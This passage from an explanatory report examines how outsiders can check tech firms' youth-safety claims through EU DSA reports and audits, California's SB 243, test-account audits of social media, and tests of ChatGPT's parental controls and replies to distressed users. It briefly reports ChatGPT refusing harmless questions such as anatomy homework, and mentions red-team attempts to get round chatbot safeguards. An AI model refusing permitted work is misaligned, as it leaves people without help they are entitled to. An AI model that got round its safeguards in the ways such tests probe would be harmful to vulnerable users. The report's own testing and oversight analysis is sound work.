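The counts may be wrong, so researchers have looked for ways to check them. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) proposes testing whether the figures in Instagram's DSA documents are consistent, both within each document and across documents. One point of comparison is a public database run by the Commission, where platforms file a short explanation of each moderation decision. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, also treats the database as a tool for verifying company reports. If a report gives 2 million removals and the database holds 1.6 million for the same period, the company should explain the difference. But if both show 2 million,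 both figures may have come from the same faulty internal system, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

### Risk assessments

The risk assessment matters more here because it must cover harm to minors and to mental wellbeing. The company again writes it and pays for it. Under Article 34, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, the first assessment is due by the day the special duties begin, and another is due at least once a year after that. A company must also do an assessment before launching a new function that is likely to affect those risks significantly.

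Article 35 then requires the company to act on what it found. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the requirement that the measures be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" and tailored to the specific risks. The DSA lists age verification and parental controls among the possible measures. So a feature that a company advertises to parents can also appear in its risk assessment, where the company has to explain more about it.

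Instagram reminds teenagers to leave the app after 60 minutes. Meta can present the reminder as helpful in an announcement, but to rely on it as a mitigation in a risk assessment, Meta would need to identify a risk, such as excessive use, and explain why the reminder is an effective response. A reader could then look for evidence missing from the announcement, such as how many teenagers close the app when the reminder appears. If the assessment only describes the reminder, that suggests Meta either doesn't know whether it works or prefers not to say.

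Companies have some reason to take risk assessments seriously. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, a shopping platform, €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products on its service, according to the advertising news site PPC Land (2026). A social network that ignored a known danger to teenagers could be fined on the same grounds. However, regulators and lawyers suing the company can use a frank assessment against it, so the people who write it have a reason to be vague.

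According to guidance from the European Commission, a company must send its risk assessment to the Commission and its national regulator as soon as the assessment is complete, but can wait to make it public until three months after receiving its yearly audit report. Because the first audit comes a year after the duties begin, the Commission encourages but does not require companies to publish their first-year assessment.

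A company may also remove parts of the public version to protect confidential information, the security of its service, public security or its users. Regulators still get the full text, with reasons for every cut. The Commission wants companies to black out passages so that readers can see how much is missing, and says it may treat unjustified cuts as a breach of the law.

Information passes the test for confidentiality only if few people know it, disclosing it is likely to cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection. A company might want to hide the share of teenagers who dismiss a time reminder because the figure is embarrassing, but that alone should not be enough. Even though few outsiders would know the figure, the company would still have to show that releasing it would do serious harm and that this harm outweighed the public's interest.

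### How an audit works

Every year, very large services must also pay for an independent audit. They choose the auditor themselves, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) points out in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed procedure.

Before testing starts, the company gives the auditor a description of its internal controls, its past measurements and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor then estimates the risk of reaching a wrong verdict and designs its checks accordingly. It can examine data, interview staff and run tests, and the company must not interfere with its choice of methods. For each legal duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The report must also explain anything the auditor could not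 check.

If the overall opinion is anything less than "positive", the auditor recommends changes. Under Article 37, as reproduced by Prighter, the company has one month to set out what it will do, and it must justify rejecting any recommendation. The public gets the auditor's report and the company's response together, under the same redaction rules as the risk assessment.

The auditor has to reach "reasonable assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence. The regulation divides the risk of a wrong verdict into three parts that come from financial auditing, where auditors often multiply them:

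audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a service of this kind breaks the rule. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss the problem, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. Multiplying invented values of 40%, 50% and 25% for these gives an audit risk of 5%. If the auditor decides that the company's checks are worthless, control risk rises to 100%, and the auditor must do more testing to halve detection risk to 12.5% and keep audit risk at 5%. The regulation doesn't prescribe this formula, but it similarly calls for a wider mix of methods when internal controls are weak.

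An auditor can therefore confirm a function claim with far more certainty than someone using a test account. For Instagram's reminder, the auditor could request the logs of every teenage account that passed 60 minutes on a given day and count how many received it. Under the regulation, auditors should also ask whether a service's age checks are effective and how the company monitors them. This matters because a 14-year-old whose account has an adult birthday won't get a reminder meant for teenagers.

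Auditors could also examine chatbots in detail. The regulation mentions chat functions built on large language models. Under it, auditors should first assess the company's controls and then choose suitable tests. The methods it lists for algorithmic systems in general include simulated environments and adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. An auditor of ChatGPT could ask for the written standards and detector error rates that OpenAI left out of its October 2025 post. The auditor could also have its own clinicians grade a sample of replies.

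The size of that sample would matter. An auditor who read 300 randomly chosen replies to people in distress and found no failures could be about 95% confident that the true failure rate was below 1%, because a 1% failure rate would produce a sample with no failures only about one time in twenty. At ChatGPT's scale, even a rate that low could mean thousands of bad replies a week. The regulation requires auditors to justify their sample sizes in the report, so readers can do this calculation if the company doesn't redact the numbers.

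### The company's own benchmarks

The most serious weakness is in the standard that auditors apply. The regulation requires them to base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks. If the company meets a benchmark that the auditor has reservations about, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments". A company can therefore set a low benchmark and still pass, with the auditor's doubts recorded as a comment.

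Suppose a company's benchmark requires a time reminder to appear for 95% of the teenagers who reach the limit, and the auditor finds that it appears for 97%, so the reminder passes. Even if the auditor adds that a better benchmark would measure whether teenagers then stopped scrolling, the company can still announce that independent auditors gave it a positive result. That result would support a function claim but not a benefit claim.

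The rules allow auditors to be tougher. The DSA requires mitigations to be effective, and the regulation directs auditors to be sceptical and to use outside sources, including other companies' audit reports. A determined auditor could decide that a count of reminders shown is no evidence that they work, and refuse a positive conclusion. But the audit procedure doesn't require the company to have run an experiment, so an auditor who asks for proof of benefit may find there is none.

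In an audit report, the benchmark for each duty is therefore more informative than the verdict. The audit's scope also matters. X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) follows the official template, which opens with a question about whether the report assesses compliance with all the relevant obligations. If an auditor left out the protection of minors, the company's good results elsewhere would not be evidence about its teen features.

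### How independent the auditors are

An auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient with its client. The DSA tries to limit this. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The firm must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must agree not to for 12 months after it. It can audit the same company under the DSA for at most ten years in a row.

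Even a one-off test of a company's moderation system counts as a related service, so a consultancy that has done one must wait a year before it can do the DSA audit. But the firm that audits the company's accounts can do the DSA audit too, and an auditor can keep the same client for up to ten years, which gives it a reason to keep the company happy. The company also chooses its own auditor, which can favour firms with a reputation for being easy to work with.

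The Commission's regulation presents audits as one of several sources for regulators, who also see the unredacted reports and can investigate for themselves. Auditors must attach their contracts to the report and declare their interests, which makes an improper arrangement harder to hide. These are reasonable safeguards against corruption, but they help less when an honest auditor accepts a weak benchmark.

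KPMG, itself a large audit firm, reviewed published DSA audits and concluded that outcomes "steadily improve", although companies still had difficulty with content moderation and transparency reporting. Companies may be complying better, but they may also have learned to write benchmarks they can meet, or auditors may have become more lenient. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing the benchmarks from year to year. KPMG also notes that the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors have widened what auditors can check, which should make the reports more useful on teen safety.

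A negative conclusion deserves more weight than a positive one, since an auditor has little to gain by wrongly failing a paying client.

### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that had until then contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. The Commission's announcement, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (reposted by a trade association), calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts in several ways, "including by searching the web".

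The Commission relied on OpenAI's own count of 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU. PPC Land notes that the Commission publishes such figures without endorsing the method behind them. The margin for error hardly matters here, because the figure is about three and a half times the threshold. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* has since reported 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026. That is up 54% from the 120.4 million that *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) cites for the same period a year earlier.

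The user counts OpenAI reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) cover only people who use ChatGPT's search features, so they can't serve as the denominator for a wellbeing rate, such as the share of European users who show signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI warns against using the figures for anything except compliance with the DSA.

OpenAI will now have to produce all three documents described above. It must also publish a repository of its advertisements, offer at least one content recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling, and give vetted researchers access to data. A spokesperson told The Irish Times that the company was preparing to comply (*ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*).

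Sources give different start dates for the duties. The Irish Times and PPC Land reported the end of December 2026, while the Commission's announcement gave "by January 2027". Both fit the rule that the duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company. The exact day can depend on when the company acknowledges receipt, which is why audit deadlines for the first group of designated services were spread over about a week. An early summary in MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, which doesn't fit the rule.

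Counting from the turn of the year, the main dates for ChatGPT should be roughly these:

| Document | Latest date for OpenAI to complete it | When the public can read it |
|---|---|---|
| First risk assessment | Turn of the year 2026–27 | Perhaps never; the Commission encourages publication but doesn't require it |
| First transparency report under the stricter rules | About the start of March 2027 | On the same date, then every six months |
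| First audit report | About the turn of the year 2027–28 | Within three months, so by about the start of April 2028 |
| Risk assessment and mitigations from the first audited year | During 2027 | With the audit report |

Outsiders may have to wait until 2028, about 19 months after ChatGPT's designation, for the first audited evidence about it. By then, some of the models the audit describes may have few users. Penalties could take even longer. The Commission fined Temu almost exactly two years after designating it, and the DSA sets no deadline for finishing such cases.

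### Whether the duties reach ordinary chat

How much these duties help outsiders check wellbeing claims depends largely on whether they cover all of ChatGPT or only its search function. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they want to die, or who talks to it every evening for company, may never trigger a web search. If the duties cover only search, OpenAI might have to examine what ChatGPT finds when a user looks up suicide methods, but not whether it encourages emotional dependence.

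Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, considers it an open question whether the designation covers all of ChatGPT or only its search service. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, he notes that the Commission acted because the search service had passed the threshold, but the designation refers simply to "ChatGPT". According to MLex, a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them separately would leave gaps.

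One argument for reading the DSA narrowly is that it regulates intermediaries, companies that carry, store or help people find other people's content, while a chatbot mostly writes its own. Joan Barata, a law professor, told Tech Policy Press in 2025 that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the law's three main categories of intermediary. A Commission source quoted by Agence Europe justified comparing ChatGPT to a search engine by saying that it can direct users to a website. That reasoning doesn't obviously apply to conversations that include no websites.

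Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, give the main argument on the other side. Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service *and its related systems*, and they think the chat function could qualify as a related system. The Commission uses similar words in its announcement, claiming power to investigate the functions behind the designated services and, "where applicable, any related system". Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the decision does not seem to distinguish between ChatGPT's functions, and compare it with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging. The comparison could support either side, since it also shows that a designation can rest on only one part of an app.

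Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT resembles a search engine even when it does not use the web, because it answers questions on any subject from information it learned in training. This seems too broad, since the legal definition requires a service that searches "in principle, all websites", and the rule for counting users refers to indexed information. By their reasoning, a large enough offline encyclopaedia might also be a search engine. Their point that ChatGPT has some features of a platform, such as custom versions of the chatbot, is more convincing.

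Separating the two functions would also create a practical problem. Olaizola Rosenblat points out that ChatGPT automatically determines when to search, and Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that 46% of queries trigger a search. Under a strict division, a single conversation could move in and out of the law's scope from one reply to the next. For example, an auditor would have to assess a reply in which ChatGPT looked up a local helpline but ignore its previous reply to the user's despair.

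Vermeulen and Lemoine's fallback argument is probably their strongest. They write that even if chat isn't a related system, the design of the underlying model affects the answers ChatGPT gives when it searches, so the model is open to scrutiny. That scrutiny would cover safeguards that OpenAI trains into the model, such as refusing to give instructions for suicide. Features built around the model, such as break reminders and Trusted Contact, would be harder to cover with this argument.

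A broad reading seems more workable, and under the 2023 audit rules, auditors were already expected to examine chat functions at designated companies. But those rules may have been written for chatbots inside social networks, and they can't settle what counts as ChatGPT's "service". OpenAI did not contest the search-engine label, according to Olaizola Rosenblat. It could still argue that the duties apply only to search. OpenAI's first published risk assessment should show which reading the company has adopted. If the Commission takes the broad view, Bassini thinks it could require measures inside the app to protect users' mental wellbeing, possibly including emergency mechanisms for people in immediate danger.

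Pinsent Masons describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service in this tier of the law. Claude and Character.AI therefore do not have to produce these documents. Meta AI may have to, because it is part of apps such as Instagram. Agence Europe reported the Commission's view that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company had integrated them into an already designated service.

### Reporting in California

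California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, is narrower and applies regardless of a company's size. It took effect in January 2026 and covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. That definition clearly fits Character.AI and may well fit general assistants such as ChatGPT. The law exempts some products, such as bots used only for customer service.

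Under the law as California enacted it in October 2025, operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services when they express suicidal thoughts. They must publish details of the protocol on their websites. From 1 July 2027, they must also send a yearly report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention with three things in it:

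- the number of crisis referrals that the operator showed to users in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to suicidal ideation by users
- its protocols for stopping the chatbot from producing responses about suicidal ideation or actions

Operators write and pay for their own reports, which may not include personal information about users. The office must post data from the reports on its website. The law does not require an outside audit. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but they don't have to report how accurate those methods are.

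The published count will be hard to interpret because it includes referrals shown by mistake. Suppose two chatbots each have 10,000 conversations a year in which a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The first shows a referral in 9,000 of them and never shows one by mistake. The second shows a referral in only 5,000, but also shows 4,000 to people who were discussing a novel or a news story. Both operators would report 9,000 referrals, although the second chatbot misses five times as many conversations with people at risk.

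Earlier versions of the bill would have partly addressed this by requiring independent audits and a count of how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide. That count would have recorded failures, not just activity. Legislators removed both requirements before the bill passed.

The protocols may be more useful than the count, since they give outsiders a written promise to test. They also have some legal force, because a person injured by a violation of the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't require operators to report any figures.

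## Tests of safety features with made-up accounts

Outsiders can use test accounts to check many function claims without relying on the law or the company. Since 2025, researchers have done this in two large audits of social media and several smaller tests of ChatGPT's parental controls.

### How the method works

The testers begin by listing what the company has advertised. There is a lot to list. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (2025) covers 352 press releases and safety posts that Meta, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat published between 2019 and 2024. Some promises are too vague to test. Lexie Matsumoto, a co-author of the larger audit, gave the example of "We make it difficult", with no explanation of how (*Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds*, The Star, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times).

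Next, the testers create accounts. For Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a September 2025 audit of Instagram, they played three roles: a teenager, a supervising parent, and a stranger or bully trying to reach the teenager. The teenage accounts kept Instagram's default settings. The testers used them right after creating them and again two weeks later, when Instagram had some activity to base its recommendations on.

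They then wrote a scenario for each feature, setting out which account to use, when the feature should activate and what it should do. In some scenarios the teenager uses the app normally, and in others the teenager or a stranger tries to get round a restriction. The testers ran the scenarios on iPhones, recorded the screen and rated each feature against a fixed rubric.

The method comes from computer security, where "red teams" attack a system to find its weaknesses. Fairplay compares it to crash-testing a car. The tests check whether safety features work, but Fairplay doesn't estimate how often teenagers see harmful content or hear from strangers.

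### Instagram's safety tools in 2025

Arturo Béjar, who led work on user safety at Facebook until 2015 and later returned as a consultant on wellbeing at Instagram, started the audit. He began testing Instagram's tools in March 2025 and quickly found problems with most of them. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*, that he then approached Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, because of her experience in security. Her research group, Cybersecurity for Democracy, which spans Northeastern and New York University, ran its own tests with him in June and July. The campaign groups Fairplay, the Molly Rose Foundation and ParentsSOS joined them in producing the report.

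Meta's website listed 53 safety tools for Instagram. The testers left out two because testing them would have meant uploading harmful content, and four that they didn't consider safety features. They rated a tool red if Meta had removed it, or if a user could get round it by accident or with less than three minutes' effort. They rated it yellow if it worked but had an important limitation, such as being off by default, and green if it worked, was on by default, prevented harm and made the platform safer for other users too.

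| Area | Tools tested | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 13 | 6 | 5 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Time spent | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental controls | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 47 | 30 (64%) | 9 (19%) | 8 (17%) |

One tool that failed was a warning Meta announced in 2019, which asks people to reconsider a hurtful comment before they post it. The testers posted an insult Meta had used as an example in the announcement, and no warning appeared.

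Instagram's search protections hide results for searches about suicide and self-harm and offer links to help, but they worked only for certain queries that the testers typed in full. Misspelled and half-typed queries brought up accounts that promoted self-harm, even when Meta's AI assistant had recognised the topic on the same screen.

Meta announced in 2021 that adults could no longer start private chats with teenagers who didn't follow them. In March 2025, the testers found that an adult could still do so by replying to a teenager's Story, a type of temporary post. Meta had fixed this by April, but the chats the testers had already started stayed open, with no safety notice.

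Meta spokesman Andy Stone called some of the findings "dangerously misleading" in Daily Sabah's *Teens still at risk on Instagram despite safety features* (2025), a Reuters story. He said that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. His statement included no figures, but it could be true even if every rating in the audit is right. A filter that misses some harmful material can still block the rest, and a handful of test accounts can't measure how much it blocks.

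Reuters also ran its own tests. Instagram had blocked a phrase common on accounts that promote eating disorders, but a reporter using a teenage test account typed it without the space and got anorexia-related content. Reuters saw internal documents containing earlier warnings that Meta was failing to maintain its systems for detecting such material. These findings make it unlikely that Béjar and the academics were simply unlucky with their searches.

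However, Fairplay's headline figure is harsher than its evidence supports. Fairplay states that only 17% of the tools worked as advertised, but its rubric defines yellow tools as "effective as described" too. If the testers followed that definition, 17 of the 47 tools, or 36%, worked as Meta said they would. The 17% passed a harder test, which included being on by default and protecting the wider community. Parents may well want tools that pass this test, but a tool can fail it and still work as Meta described.

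Some of the ratings are also questionable. One entry on Meta's list was a tool for resetting a user's recommendations. Instead of trying it, the testers tried the separate "not interested" button, which had little effect, and they seem to have rated the whole entry red. A dashboard that shows time spent apparently got a green rating, which seems generous because it isn't on by default.

### Four platforms in 2026

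In June 2026 the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of NYU and Northeastern, published a broader audit, which its researchers summarise in the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. According to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*, the researchers spent seven months testing features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. They judged that 51 of the 86 features failed.

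Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* sorts the failures into three groups. Nine features were "missing" because the researchers couldn't trigger them. Another 34 were "broken" because they failed in a way that defeated their purpose or a child could easily get round them. The remaining eight worked but were "buried", meaning they were too hard for a child to find or set up. If the researchers had checked only whether the features worked, 43 would have failed, exactly half of those tested.

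The failure rates for each platform come from Duffy, in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*, a CNN story:

| Platform | Features tested | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 12 | 50% |

Northeastern University's article instead lists 20 failures for Instagram and 10 for YouTube, which would bring the total to 50, whereas Duffy's rates fit the reported total of 51. The ranking is fragile either way. If the researchers had judged two of Snapchat's features differently, its failure rate would have dropped to 55%, the same as YouTube's.

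Results varied by type of feature. Every safeguard against bullying and similar conduct failed on all four platforms, and only a third of the tools for curbing compulsive use succeeded. The successes included Instagram's private-by-default accounts for teenagers and TikTok's version for under-13s, which lets them watch videos but not comment or send messages. Edelson concluded that companies do best when they make the safest setting the default or, for the youngest users, remove the risky function altogether. That seems right, because a filter has to recognise many variations of a harmful phrase, and removing messaging avoids that problem.

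### How the companies replied

All four companies defended their features, but some of their replies are more useful to an outsider than others. TikTok told Duffy that an internal review had confirmed that its features worked as intended, but gave no details of the review. YouTube said that 84% of parents agreed that its supervised accounts gave them confidence in their child's safety. That figure covers only parents who had used the tools, and parents can feel confident in a tool that doesn't work. It also doesn't address the researchers' findings, because they hadn't tested parental controls.

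Meta made two objections that other people can check. The audit had listed Instagram's warning about hurtful comments as missing because it didn't appear when the researchers used one teenage account to bully another. Instagram replied that the warning isn't designed to appear when the two users follow each other. The researchers could settle this by repeating the test with accounts that don't follow each other. If the accounts in the 2025 audit also followed each other, the same rule might explain that audit's result. Parents might still object to the rule, since much bullying happens between teenagers who know each other.

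Meta also suggested that the researchers never saw a warning screen for sensitive content because no sensitive content had appeared in their feeds. This is a fair point, since a feature that doesn't appear may be missing, or the testers may not have met the conditions for it. In 2025, for example, testers couldn't trigger Instagram's warning about offensive captions in March, but they could in July. Seeing harmful material get through a filter is much stronger evidence of failure than not seeing a feature appear.

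Other disputes are about what the companies promised. By 2026, Instagram was preventing adults from starting chats with teenagers who didn't follow them. The researchers still called the protection "compromised" because a teenager could message an adult stranger, who could then reply freely. Meta said this was intended, since the teenager had chosen to make contact. Meta is right on the literal wording of its 2021 promise. This distinction is easy to miss. Engadget's *Half of social media child safety features don't work, report claims* carries a correction for implying that an Instagram contact feature had failed when the study found that it worked as intended.

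Snapchat's case is less clear. In *Our response to The Heat Initiative/ParentsTogether Action Report* (2026), Snap says it doesn't allow direct messages between people who are neither friends on the app nor in each other's contacts. Using an adult account, the researchers found a child's account and sent it messages. The child received a friend request and, after accepting it, could read everything the adult had already written. The researchers saw no warning when the child accepted. Snap could argue that the messages arrived only once the two were friends, but a parent would probably take the promise to mean that a stranger couldn't write to their child at all.

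### What the failure rates can support

Both audits give every feature equal weight, so a tool for pinning a friendly comment to the top of a post counts as much as the rule that stops adults from messaging teenagers. The 2025 list is really a list of announcements, so some double counting is unavoidable. Meta's limits on messages from adults appear twice, in 2021 and 2024, and the launch of Teen Accounts in the EU counts as a tool although it only extended existing features to more countries. A company could improve its score by announcing trivial tools that work. It would be more useful to know which features fail than what percentage do.

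The testers also choose the scenarios. A Snap spokeswoman complained that the researchers had deliberately bypassed protections in ways that typical users don't. That is true of some tests, which did so on purpose because teenagers do try to get round restrictions, and so do adults who want to reach teenagers. But her objection doesn't explain the failures that took no effort to produce. Duffy reports that when a child's account began typing "eating disorder" into Instagram, the app suggested misspelled versions that could get past the filter.

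Snap argued more broadly against test accounts in its letter responding to a different study by two campaign groups, the Heat Initiative and ParentsTogether Action. After Babel's *What Does a 13-Year-Old See on Snapchat in a Normal Week?* describes how the study used two new accounts registered to 13-year-olds, with six hours of viewing on each. Snap accepts that this method might reveal unusual problems, but does not accept that it shows what a typical teenager experiences.

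Snap is right that two accounts are too few to show how common harmful videos are on teenagers' accounts. Even if the two had been a random sample and both had received harmful videos, the true share of accounts affected could be as low as about 22%, because at that share both accounts in a sample of two would be affected about one time in twenty (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05). The objection is much weaker against a test of a claim about what a feature does. If a company says that adults can't start a chat with a teenager who doesn't follow them, one adult account that does so is enough to disprove the claim.

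Features also change after a test, sometimes because of it. The researchers warned Instagram and Snapchat about the most serious problems before publishing the 2026 audit, and they told TikTok that its search page was suggesting harmful terms to a teenage account. When a New York Times reporter checked in late June, those suggestions were gone, but after a few searches about dieting, the page for suggested content filled with posts that glorified not eating. On Snapchat, the newspaper could still reproduce the findings about strangers nearly a month after the researchers reported them. Retests like these show how a company responds to a known problem, which a single audit can't do.

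The two audits of Instagram don't show whether its tools improved, because they used different lists of tools and different rubrics, and the second left out parental controls. In the 2025 audit 64% of the tools got a red rating, and in the 2026 audit 66% failed. To measure progress, someone would need to run the same scenarios again.

Some of the people involved also campaign for regulation. The groups behind the 2025 report want the US Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act. Béjar told Hendrix that he had brought in campaigners because he thinks only regulation will make the products safer. Snap points out that the stated mission of the Heat Initiative, which supported both audits, includes "catalyzing" lawsuits against technology companies. Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write the passages on legislation.

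These commitments could influence which scenarios the testers choose and how they judge borderline cases. They show most clearly in the commentary. For example, Fairplay suggests that hundreds of thousands of risky interactions may have happened before Meta fixed the flaw in its messaging rules, but the audit didn't measure how often anyone used that flaw. The individual tests are harder to distort because anyone with a phone can repeat them.

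Even a feature that passes may do no good, since teenagers can dismiss a reminder that works perfectly.

### What replication adds

Reuters and The New York Times both reproduced some of the findings, which makes it unlikely that the testers invented or misread them. But reporters tend to check the most striking examples, so their tests support the claim that particular features failed, but not the claim that about 60% did.

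To check the overall rate, a second team would need to rate every feature without knowing the first team's verdicts. Fairplay has made this possible for Instagram by publishing its rubric and a spreadsheet of the tools with the question it asked about each. It doesn't report how often two testers gave the same tool the same rating, even though testers may disagree about whether a workaround is "trivially easy" or a limitation is serious. A published protocol also makes a company's reply easier to judge. Meta said that the 2025 report misstated how its tools work, and it could have identified which of the 47 verdicts it considered wrong.

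Testers can also use legal requirements as their standard. *Child Cruelty By Design* (2025), from the Children's Advocacy Institute, tested reporting tools on Instagram, Facebook, Snapchat and TikTok against two California laws. One requires a "prominent" way to report cyberbullying, and the other a "reasonably accessible" way to report sexual abuse material. Testers still have to decide what counts as prominent, but a company can't object that they made up the requirement.

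### Parental controls

According to LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change*, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat have been moving away from protective defaults and towards tools such as parental controls, which makes the gap in the 2026 audit more important. The 2025 audit did test Instagram's parental supervision. Instagram asked the parent to approve changes to a teenager's settings, as Meta had promised. But when Instagram recommended violent and self-harm content to the teenage account, the parent's account showed no sign of it. Meta had said that parents could see which topics their teenager was looking at, but they could see only the topics the teenager had picked from a list.

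In *Introducing parental controls* (September 2025), OpenAI announced alerts for parents when ChatGPT detects that a teenager may be in serious distress. A month later, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that rates technology for families, reported that alerts about suicide or self-harm often reached its testers more than 24 hours after the conversation. A test that checked only whether an alert arrived would have missed this delay, which could make the alert useless in an emergency. Common Sense Media also found that determined teenagers could easily get round the controls. OpenAI's help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, states that either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time.

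Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System*, tested a wider range of risks. They linked a child's account to a parent's, held conversations in seven risk areas and watched the parent's inbox. The parent got no alerts about privacy violations, fraud, hate speech or malware, and got them only some of the time for physical harm, pornography and some health questions. ChatGPT also refused some harmless questions, including anatomy homework, without alerting the parent.

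The four areas without alerts don't show that OpenAI broke a promise. On its help page, OpenAI offers notifications only "in limited situations", and Ersoz and colleagues acknowledge that the company may have left those areas out on purpose. The inconsistent alerts about physical harm are more worrying, though not every such conversation would justify contacting a parent. The study is also limited because its questions didn't come from real children, an OpenAI model did most of the grading, and some alerts may have been lost in the email system.

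In another test, for the Family Online Safety Institute, Zhu found that some of the controls took effect late (*Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*). TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* notes that OpenAI's documentation now warns parents that changes may not apply immediately and that some affect only new conversations.

All three tests of ChatGPT's controls took place before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, so they don't show how well that version works. Common Sense Media had not yet tested the new version when it published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* in August 2026. It also argued that parental controls don't help most families, because parents don't understand them or don't turn them on. Test accounts can't show how many parents understand the controls or turn them on, because the researchers link the accounts and choose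 the settings themselves.

Testers have also checked whether OpenAI answers complaints. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT replies through the form that OpenAI provides under the DSA. OpenAI did not respond to 19 of the 20 reports. This result hardly depends on the testers' judgement, unlike a safety rating.

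### Age checks

Most of these tests used accounts with a teenager's birthday, so they show how a product treats young people who give their real age, which many don't. Fairplay points out that if a 10-year-old joins Instagram by claiming to be 13, the app will treat the child as an adult at 15.

The 2025 testers found that Instagram asked for proof when they tried to change the age on a teenage account. But it repeatedly recommended videos in which children said they were six to nine years old, well below the minimum age of 13. Reporting an underage account took seven steps and had to be finished on a separate website. These findings show that Instagram missed some young children who had openly stated their age, but the tests did not measure what share of them it missed.

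Age-prediction software is harder to test with made-up accounts. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI's system relies on signals from the account, including the general topics of conversation. A new account provides few signals, and an adult imitating a 14-year-old may not produce the same ones as a real 14-year-old. If the software classes the made-up account as an adult's, the tester can't tell whether it would also misclassify a real teenager's. A proper test would need established accounts belonging to people whose ages the researchers know. It would also need to include adults, because software that classed everyone as a teenager would pass a test on minors alone. LSE found in May 2026 that age checks were common on services that children use, but that hardly anyone had audited them.

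## Tests of chatbots with simulated users

Outsiders can use a test account to check whether ChatGPT alerts a parent, but to check how a chatbot replies to someone in distress, they need conversations and a way to grade them. Leaving a suicidal person alone with a chatbot as a test would be unethical, so most testers rely on simulated users, who are scripted, role-played or AI-generated.

### How testers simulate a user

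The simplest test is one prompt and one reply. It is cheap, and every model can get the same words. Benson, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Please Reach Out*, used this design to study when models recommend human help. They described 42 symptoms from standard depression and anxiety questionnaires at four levels of severity, with five wordings for each level, which gave 840 prompts. If a model recommends a doctor for severe insomnia but not for mild, severity is the likely reason. But one reply can't show how a chatbot behaves after an hour of conversation. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with recent mental health concerns, warns that single-reply tests may miss harm that builds up over many messages.

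Clinicians can also play the patient. In 2025 a psychiatrist from King's College London and a clinical psychologist acted out textbook cases with ChatGPT, including a suicidal teenager and a person with psychosis, as Lawes reported for LBC. Mpathic, a Seattle company, did the same in 300 role-plays about suicide, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. Other researchers have tried to get around a chatbot's safeguards, as Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes.

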